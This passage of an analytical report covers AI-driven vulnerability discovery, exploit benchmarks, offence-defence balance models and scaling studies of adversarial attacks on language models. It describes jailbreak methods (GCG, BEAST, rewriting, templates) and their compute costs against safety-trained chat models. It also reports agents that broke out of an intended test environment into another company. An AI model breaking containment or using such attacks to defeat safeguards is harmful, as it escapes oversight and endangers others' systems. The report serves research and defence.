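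Maintainers now do more of the reviewing themselves. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 were sent without an independent check. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a scanner that sends its findings directly to projects that sign up, because the company lacked the staff to validate them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. It would add to the backlog of a project that is already behind.

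Funding may help more than finding more flaws. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web (2026). The grants will pay for patching, automating scans and repairs, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, though a person still has to approve every patch.

### How dangerous the flaws are

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) compared vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that 50 per cent of the AI-found ones let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google rated 58 per cent of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39 per cent as low, compared with 28 and 69 per cent of the others. This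 leaves about 3 per cent of each group above medium risk, so the AI-found flaws were more often medium risk but apparently no more likely to be rated above it.

Google cautions that the difference largely reflects which software researchers have their agents search. Someone who pays for a search will usually choose important software exposed to the internet, where flaws tend to be more serious whoever finds them. Public records also miss many of the flaws that AI discovers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws, but it suggests that the searches are finding more than trivial ones.

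Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. Most of the increase in exploitation came from flaws that were already public. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, though there were 22 in August.

VulnCheck's figures provide little evidence that attackers prefer flaws found by AI. It identified 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. The Next Web notes that this is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped. But the rate could also be low because defenders are finding and fixing flaws in time, and exploitation rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Attackers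 are also using AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned wide-scale use of a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop.

### Measuring exploit development

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, for example to run the attacker's code. Building one is often much harder than showing that the flaw exists. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results as of May 2026 on three benchmarks, all of which use flaws that people had already discovered.

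ExploitBench gives a model 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patches. It checks automatically for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. It repeats each attack with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address it recorded earlier. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with its developer's own tools. One of Mythos Preview's exploits used a plan that two human experts had dismissed as too complicated.

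ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. A model has two hours to break into a target and retrieve a secret that changes with each attempt. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 cases, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the intended one. That leaves 157 successes, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The main test switches off some protections that real systems have, so success rates would probably be lower on properly protected machines.

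SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal, in a simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the updated test for a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Money is an appealing measure because nobody has to judge how severe each flaw is. But with only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can account for most of the difference between models.

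The ability to exploit software flaws rose abruptly from one generation of models to the next. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to build exploits from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, so a model's ability to find them is a poor guide to whether it can exploit them.

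### Training agents to attack for the sake of defence

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders should deliberately build such abilities. They begin with the cost of labour. A tailored attack used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers saved their effort for valuable targets or ran the same crude attack against everyone. If a break-in earns $500, an attack that takes $5,000 of an expert's time is not worth making, but an agent that spends $1 on each target breaks even if it succeeds once in 500 tries. Small organisations with unusual software, which used to be safe because attackers ignored them, become worth attacking.

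AI companies try to prevent attackers from misusing their models by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse, blocking harmful outputs and restricting access. Zhuo and colleagues argue that none of these measures will stop an attacker who has downloaded a model and can retrain it. They conclude that defenders need to know what such an attacker could do, and can find out only by building attacking agents themselves. They propose benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained by reinforcement learning in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. Ranges suit this training because an exploit either works or fails. Developers would keep the attacking agents inside the ranges and use records of their attacks to train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws. They could then release these defensive agents.

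Someone could misuse the attacking agents, and Zhuo and colleagues accept that limiting them to responsible users is a major unsolved problem. They suggest strict access controls. The agents could also cause harm by accident. Carrier Management (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. The agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in an isolated test environment. Zhuo and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, and it failed at a leading AI company five months after they published their proposal. Better isolation may still be possible, but a plan that depends on containment has to allow for failures.

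The plan to release agents that can only defend is also doubtful. Carlini and colleagues observe that improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. An agent that can explain exactly why code is unsafe has already done much of an attacker's work. Developers could train it to refuse to help exploit the flaw, but Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that such training stops working once an attacker has the model.

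Events have weakened both the objection and the plan. In February, Zhuo and colleagues described agents trained to discover zero-days as largely unexplored. Two months later, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit them without special training. If models gain this ability anyway as they get better at programming, refusing to teach it will not keep it from attackers for long. Special training might still make an agent considerably more dangerous than a general model, but nobody has published a comparison that establishes how much.

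How much attacking agents would help defenders depends on which step slows them down. Defenders can fix a memory error without building an exploit for it, and in 2026 they had more findings than they could check. The agents would be most useful for rating severity, where a working exploit resolves a dispute that might otherwise take an overworked maintainer hours.

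## How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Attackers and defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, so a better tool does not obviously help one side more. The result depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models to show that this balance can shift even when both sides increase their spending at the same rate. In their model of software flaws, more spending favours attackers at first and defenders later.

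### The ratio an attacker needs

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests:

$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures the attacker's success, such as the territory an invader captures or the number of zero-days a hacker acquires. Investment can mean money, effort or capability, so a tool that doubles what an hour of searching finds has the same effect in the model as doubling the hours.

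The balance between attacker and defender can change as both sides spend more, though earlier writers often gave it as a single number. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. That ratio implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which can easily be wrong. A country that builds a wall along half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go round it. If the country doubles the budget and finishes the wall, the invader will need far more than twice the force.

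Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the ratio depend on how much the defender has spent. Their main measure, the ratio-for-success, is

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A, D) = S^*\}}$$

where S\* is the level of success the attacker wants, and the denominator is the least the attacker can spend and still expect it. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If the ratio rises as D grows, further spending favours attackers, and if it falls, further spending favours defenders.

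To apply this to zero-days, they suppose that a program has N flaws and that both sides search for them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. Then

$$F(A, D) = \min\{N, A\} \cdot \frac{N - \min\{N, D\}}{N}$$

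The number of flaws the attacker can use depends on how many it finds and what share of all flaws the defender has missed. When both sides have searched only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. If both keep searching, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has little left to use.

### A program with 100 flaws

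Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100·p(1 − p). The chance of at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰⁰.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
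| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The expected number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half the flaws. The ratio-for-success, which divides the defender's effort by the effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw, also peaks when the defender has found half. At that point the defender has spent 50 units and the attacker needs only 2, a ratio of 25. If the defender has spent 90 units, the attacker needs 10, a ratio of 9. If the defender has spent 99, the attacker has to find all 100 flaws to expect one that still works.

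More spending still favours the defender in the end, but when the attacker needs only one flaw, this happens much later than the expected number suggests. The attacker is almost certain to succeed until each side finds more than 95 per cent of the flaws, and the chance of success drops below half only at about 99.3 per cent.

Defenders can reach that point sooner by making a single flaw less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, which used four zero-days to attack an Iranian nuclear facility. If an attack on the imaginary program needed any four usable flaws instead of one, its chance of success at 99 per cent would fall from 63 per cent to about 2 per cent.

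### When the assumptions change

The two sides may well find the same flaws, because some are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy to find and 50 are hard, and each side finds 90 per cent of the easy flaws and 10 per cent of the hard. Each side still finds half of the flaws, but the attacker now expects 9 usable flaws instead of 25.

If the two sides have different strengths, so that flaws that are easy for one to find are hard for the other, each side still finds half the flaws, but the attacker expects 41 usable ones. Dai worried about this with red teams, whose abilities may not match the attacker's. A defender should therefore search with the tools that attackers are likely to use, even if another tool finds slightly more flaws in total.

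Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people do, since people each search in their own way. They concluded that this overlap would favour defenders and might offset the initial advantage that attackers get from more searching.

Flaws also tend to become harder to find as a search goes on. If each week of work finds half of the remaining flaws, each side finds 50 per cent of all flaws in the first week, but needs nearly seven weeks to find 99 per cent and more than thirteen to find 99.99 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern holds despite diminishing returns and overlapping discoveries, though diminishing returns can mean that it takes very large investments to reach the stage that favours defenders.

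Failed repairs hurt the defender more. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, cite a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. At that failure rate, in the program with 100 flaws, the attacker expects about 8 usable flaws instead of 1 when each side finds 99 per cent. Even if both sides find every flaw, 7 remain usable. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since an incomplete fix may still make a flaw harder to exploit, but they mean that past a certain point the defender gains more from checking repairs than from searching. If the defender tests every repair and retries the failed ones once, the expected number of usable flaws left after a complete search falls from 7 to about 0.5.

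Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar limit in missile defence. Suppose a ship fires one defensive missile at each incoming missile, and each shot has a 90 per cent chance of hitting. If both sides fire 10 missiles, one gets through on average, and if both fire 100, ten do. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with enough missiles to stop every incoming one, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible.

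New code matters too. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the number of undiscovered flaws, U, with the equation

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi$$

Here η (eta) is the rate at which new flaws arrive, d is the rate at which people discover them, and χ (chi) is the rate at which they disappear undiscovered, for example when a developer deletes the code. The discovery rate d is proportional to U, so people find flaws faster when more flaws remain undiscovered.

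Suppose a program gains 10 flaws a month and searchers find 10 per cent of the flaws present each month. The program then has 100 flaws at the start of each month's search, and searchers find 10 of them. If a better tool lets them find 50 per cent, they find 50 flaws in the first month, then 30, 20 and 15, and the number gradually returns to 10. By then only about 20 flaws are present at the start of each month, so the program is much safer even though searchers find as many flaws a month as they did before. A better tool should therefore produce a surge of discoveries followed by a decline, and the decline does not mean that the flaws have run out.

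### Do flaws run out?

The model's later stage depends on defenders being able to find most of the flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that their search for flaws made a noticeable difference. He used a May 2003 snapshot of a US government vulnerability database to count the flaws found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems. If finding and fixing flaws used up a limited supply, the number should have fallen over time.

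| System | Flaws found | Statistically significant decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | No |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | No |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | No |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | No |

Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year they first appeared. Of the four years he examined, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate at which flaws were found. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

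That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. With so few flaws in each system, random variation could easily hide a moderate decline. The estimated trend was downward for three of the four systems, though no decline was large enough to rule out chance. The number of discoveries also depends on how hard people search. If more people searched these systems every year and found the same number of flaws, flaws were becoming harder to find.

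Some evidence suggests that flaws become scarcer in well-maintained software. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) summarises a study of OpenBSD that covered seven and a half years and 15 releases. People reported flaws in the system's original code significantly less often over time, but half of the flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding more. *Vulnerability Abundance* itself argues that flaws are inexhaustible and offers a formal proof that code can contain infinitely many. Even if that is true in principle, the number an attacker can find at a reasonable cost may still fall.

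Rescorla's other argument was about rediscovery. Publishing a flaw along with its fix exposes everyone who is slow to install the fix, while keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In his model, publication reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

where p_r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv is the cost of attacks while the flaw is still secret, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year. If the software will be in use for only one more year, secret attacks would have to cost more than 16 times as much as public ones to justify publication. Over ten years, the chance of rediscovery rises to about 44 per cent, and secret attacks would have to cost only about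 1.3 times as much. Rescorla's argument is therefore much weaker for software that people use for a long time.

It is weaker still if AI has made rediscovery more common, and accounts from Linux developers suggest that it has. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who wrote that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and by early 2026 was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that cases of two people finding the same bug, which "never happened before", now occurred daily. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

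These duplicates support Garfinkel and Dafoe's guess that automated tools would find the same flaws. They do not directly measure how often attackers and defenders find the same ones, because everyone on the list was reporting flaws to be fixed. The list is also private, so reporters cannot see what others have submitted (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and some duplicates described bugs that developers had fixed weeks earlier. But attackers can buy access to many of the same models, and those who do will probably find many of the same flaws.

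Frequent duplicates may mean that Linux is running out of flaws, or that everyone is using the same tools and missing the same hard flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. In the same way, if two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 are the same, they can estimate that there are 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 flaws in total. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the two teams would have about 41 in common, and the estimate would be only 61 instead of 100.

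In August 2026, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET made the optimistic case in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. Human researchers could never check all the software written over the past 30 years, but AI eventually might. Developers can also use the same tools to check new software before they release it. Discoveries of flaws would then peak and decline, and only better models would find more. Anscombe admits that this may be "misplaced optimism".

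A team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws. The team found about 600 after improving how the models searched, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. It found flaws faster than it could report them, so maintainers may not have confirmed many of these. Still, better methods more than tripled the results, so the first search was far from finding every flaw. A defender who stops when one tool finds nothing more may leave hundreds of flaws that a better tool could find.

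Lbath and colleagues consider it an open question whether searching eventually uses up the flaws. In their data, the number of severe flaws reported after being in widely used code for a decade or more rose severalfold in 2026. Such a rise is expected when a new tool reaches a large stock of old flaws, as in the first month of the imaginary program's better search, but it can't be used to work out how large the stock is.

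### Limits of patching a learned system

Software has a limited number of flaws at any one time, and a good repair normally lasts. Neither is guaranteed for a language model, because it can receive an unlimited variety of messages and may lose some of its protection when its developer retrains it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) worked out the consequences of this difference in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

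They first consider a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round of testing, the defender has at least a probability ε of discovering any attack that still works. Every repair works, and later changes never undo it. Under these conditions the defender will eventually block every attack, and the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If a defender has a 10 per cent chance of discovering each attack per round, 93 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of having blocked all of 100 attacks, and 116 rounds are enough for 1,000. The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of attacks, but it roughly doubles if the chance of discovery is halved.

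The result changes if the list of attacks keeps growing, for example because newer models accept longer conversations. The defender may eventually block every attack, but at any given moment some attack may still work. If one new attack becomes available each day and the defender blocks it the day after, an attacker can break in on any day. Such a system may therefore never reach Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defenders cover nearly everything.

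### Measuring the balance on language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how the compute needed for an attack changes with the compute used for adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained most of these models as classifiers, because a program can check a classifier's answer against the right one. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, recognising positive film reviews, identifying helpful replies, identifying harmless replies, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

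Each attack added text to the end of the input. RandomToken tried random word fragments until the model misclassified the input. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) used the model's gradient to choose which fragments to replace. BEAST didn't use the gradient; it added one fragment at a time and kept the most promising versions. The success rate was the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack but got wrong after it.

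Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Using more compute for the attack raised the success rate smoothly for models of every size.

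Howe and colleagues then hardened the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, using the current version of the model, and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. Their selection from the pool favoured recent attacks and those the model still handled badly. They also strengthened the training attacks from round to round, because a partly hardened model soon resisted weak ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

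The training also protected models against some new attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which is weaker. Training against RandomToken gave much less protection against GCG, which still succeeded up to about 75 per cent of the time against small models. Large models gained even less protection. When the attacker put the added text near the end of the message instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

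To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2 per cent success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where c is a constant for each model. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double the attack compute. The slope was below 1 for every size of model they studied.

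Suppose the slope were 0.5 (an invented value). The compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate would then grow as the square root of the defence compute, so if the defender used sixteen times as much, the attacker would need only four times as much. If both sides used sixteen times as much, the attacker would have four times what it needed and would succeed more often than before. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the ratio-for-success D/A would have risen fourfold, so growth in compute on both sides would favour attackers.

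Larger models still reduced the attacker's advantage. With the same amount of adversarial training, a larger model took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

The attack compute is also spent on a single input, while adversarial training protects the model on all inputs. A spammer who needs a separate attack for each of 1,000 messages must spend that compute 1,000 times, while the defender trains once. Whether a slope below 1 makes attacks worthwhile therefore depends on how much the attacker gains from each successful attack and whether they can reuse it.

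### Larger models

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data to find out how much more it costs to harden a larger model to the same standard. The standard was a success rate of at most 10 per cent for a GCG attack with 128 steps. For spam classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the defence compute needed grew as

$$D \propto N^{0.60}$$

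where N is now the number of parameters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to harden, while its original training costs ten times as much. Hardening therefore fell from about 0.3 per cent of the original training cost for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. The estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

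The lines for larger models were higher partly because each step of a GCG attack runs the target model. When the model is ten times larger, the attacker needs about ten times as much compute for the same 128 steps, while the defender needs about four times as much to hold the attack's success rate at 10 per cent.

The exponent may be too low, however. Howe and colleagues gave smaller models more rounds of training, up to 60 compared with 5 for the largest, and strengthened the attacks more slowly. Canale points out that this probably made small models seem to need more compute to harden than they do. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds, and their results are too uncertain to settle the question. The exponent also depends on the method. No model trained on RandomToken attacks, whatever its size, met the standard against GCG.

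In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much compute an attack needs to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. The chat models they attacked had already had their developers' ordinary safety training. The table compares two Qwen2.5 models, one about 15 times the size of the other. A teraflop here is a trillion calculations.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
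|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which uses the gradient | 20 teraflops | 400 teraflops | 20 times |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 15.5 teraflops | 38.9 teraflops | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 teraflops | 22.8 teraflops | 2.8 times |

Most of the twentyfold increase reflects the larger model's running cost, because a model 15 times larger costs about 15 times as much to run. Relative to that cost, the larger model was only about a third harder to break with GCG. The other two attacks run the target far less often, and part of their cost is for a separate model that judges the replies, which doesn't depend on the target's size. With up to ten attempts, templates still succeeded on 94 per cent of requests to the larger model, compared with 99 per cent for the smaller. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so the cheapest effective attack is a better guide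 to a model's safety than the most expensive one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found a way to attack a large model with less compute. They prepared GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded on only 15 per cent of requests, and more compute did not help, but most of the compute they needed depended on the small model's size.

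More safety training did not always make attacks harder. A version of a Qwen3 model with extra safety training resisted rewritten requests somewhat better and templates slightly better than the original did. But GCG succeeded on 67 per cent of requests to this version, compared with 36 per cent to the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings of text fragments that GCG produces.

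### Why the results differ, and how far they extend

Each of these studies changed one thing and held others fixed, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Howe and colleagues found that growth in compute favours attackers, Canale found that hardening takes relatively fewer resources as models grow, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on the attack.

| Study | What grows | What stays fixed | What happens |
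|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Adversarial training of one model | Size of the model, 2% attack success | Attack compute grows more slowly than defence compute |
| Canale | Size of the model | Number of attack steps, at most 10% attack success | Defence compute grows more slowly than the model |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Size of the model | 50% attack success, no extra hardening | Attack compute grows 20 times for one attack and 2.5 to 2.8 times for two others |

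A defender with a larger budget can spend it on more adversarial training or a larger model. The first study suggests that extra training alone will fall behind an attacker whose compute grows equally fast. The second suggests that a larger model makes better use of the training. According to the third, the benefit may be small against cheap attacks, especially ones the defender has not trained against.

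Extending these trends to the largest current models is risky. The largest model in Howe and colleagues' adversarial training had 11.6 billion parameters, and Canale's estimate stops at 2.6 billion. A trend can look steady over that range and then change, because a cost often has several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the cost of hardening were

$$100\,N^{0.5} + N^{1.2}$$

with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. Between N = 1 and N = 10, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.52, and the second part is hardly noticeable. Between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the exponent is about 1.01, and hardening no longer becomes cheaper relative to the model. Canale proved that measurements on small models underestimate the later exponent whenever the cost is a sum of this kind. The spam data show a slight upward bend that could be due to chance.

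A new method can also move the lines at any time. The agents in *Claudini* wrote better attack algorithms than people had published. An algorithm that finds the same attack with a tenth of the compute cancels a tenfold increase in the compute an attacker needs. Defenders may find more efficient methods too. Howe and colleagues mention training against changes to a model's internal values, which takes less compute than searching for attacks in text and might raise the slope.

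Finally, these studies count the compute used to train a defence but not the compute used to run it. A filter with 12 billion parameters takes roughly 100 times as much compute per message as one with 120 million, and an email provider has to run it on every message, including the harmless ones. A busy service could spend more on running a larger model than on hardening it long before attacks become too expensive for the attacker.

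## Advantages in access, timing and goals

An attacker and a defender with equal budgets and the same tools can still have very different chances of success. One may have access to the other's code, or months to prepare before the other can start. Defenders also have to keep their systems useful and obey the law, while an attacker may need only one success.

### Who can examine the system

Before developers release software, they have better access to it than anyone else. They have the source code, can ask the people who wrote it, and can search it for flaws while nobody outside has a copy. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI in time for it to be fixed before release. Murphy and Stone think the largest technology companies may soon have teams of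 AI agents check all the software they rely on before any vulnerable code goes into use.

The attacker's position improves once a defensive product is released. An attacker can buy a copy of an antivirus product, install it on an isolated machine and try thousands of malware variants without the vendor seeing any of the failures. Yuan and colleagues tested their agents on real products in a similar way, and McFadden and colleagues found that practice on one malware detector carried over well to another of the same design. Both teams were researchers, and evidence on how much criminals rehearse is scarce, partly because defenders can't observe private practice.

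A vendor can respond by keeping part of the defence on its own servers. The attacker then has to send every test to the vendor, who can study the tests or limit their number. This suits email filters and hosted language models, but not software that has to work offline.

Keeping source code secret also protects a program less than it used to. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview recent security patches and had it try to exploit the flaws they fixed. The model turned 18 patches for Firefox, whose source code is public, into 8 exploits that could run an attacker's code. It had no source code for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but still turned 21 patches into 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison of the success rates (44 and 38 per cent).

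### Head starts

An AI company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before attackers can, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes a Firefox team that had been working "around the clock" since February, using AI models to find and fix flaws.

The head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model. Open-weight models are the main concern, because anyone can download their parameters, retrain them to remove the safeguards and run them in private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* (October 2026) that the best of them are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through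 most of 2025. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, its head start has probably ended or nearly ended as of December 2026.

The lag also varies by skill. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in controlled environments where it practised finding vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's parameters publicly by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the delay allowed time for roughly one round of repairs.

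A head start helps only defenders who have the staff to use it. In Glasswing's first seven months, open-source maintainers patched about 90 flaws a month from those Anthropic reported to them. At that rate, they would need another four years to deal with the reports still open in November. Some of those reports will not need a patch, and maintainers may speed up, but a head start of six or seven months is clearly too short for projects that depend on a few volunteers.

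In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had also limited who could see the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and were adding safeguards against the models helping to develop new attacks. Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery, and a person had reached results similar to the HAWK attack within a week. It is also hard to keep a weakness secret while warning the people affected. A maintainer can prepare a software fix in private, but everyone who uses a weak cryptographic system has to replace it, and attackers can learn from the advice to do so. Valsorda inferred from the official advice which kind of public-key system was probably affected.

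### What a patch gives away

An attacker can usually study a defence before choosing how to attack it. Mądry and colleagues' formula has this order of moves, and the same order is why fixed defences did badly against the learning attackers in Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiment. A security patch increases the attacker's advantage because it shows where the old version was weak.

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published, as source code or as an update, and when users install it. During that time, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If the new version rejects lengths above 1,000, the old version probably mishandled them. The comparison narrows the search from millions of lines of code to the few that changed.

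Building exploits from patches used to require experts in reverse engineering, who were scarce. Anthropic's experiment suggests that AI models have largely removed that limit. The company's publicly available models could also build exploits when it switched off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in Firefox's source code but had not yet shipped them, so even users who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This precaution protects them less if a model can work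 out the flaw from the changed code alone.

Attackers have started to automate the same process. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's threat researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote and launched an exploit without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

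The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. These details show that the operator was a working criminal, but they do not establish how often exploit_agent's own attacks succeeded. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that defenders face large numbers of AI-written exploits that do not work. Google says that attackers' frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", so they leave traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects them to become stealthier.

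Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to examine. Language models can help turn disclosed flaws into exploits quickly. Attackers first used two flaws in PaperCut's print servers as zero-days in late August. Riley reports that security researchers then used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign whose exploits were probably written by language models hit hundreds of organisations. In one case, the attackers gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

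### Organisations that update slowly

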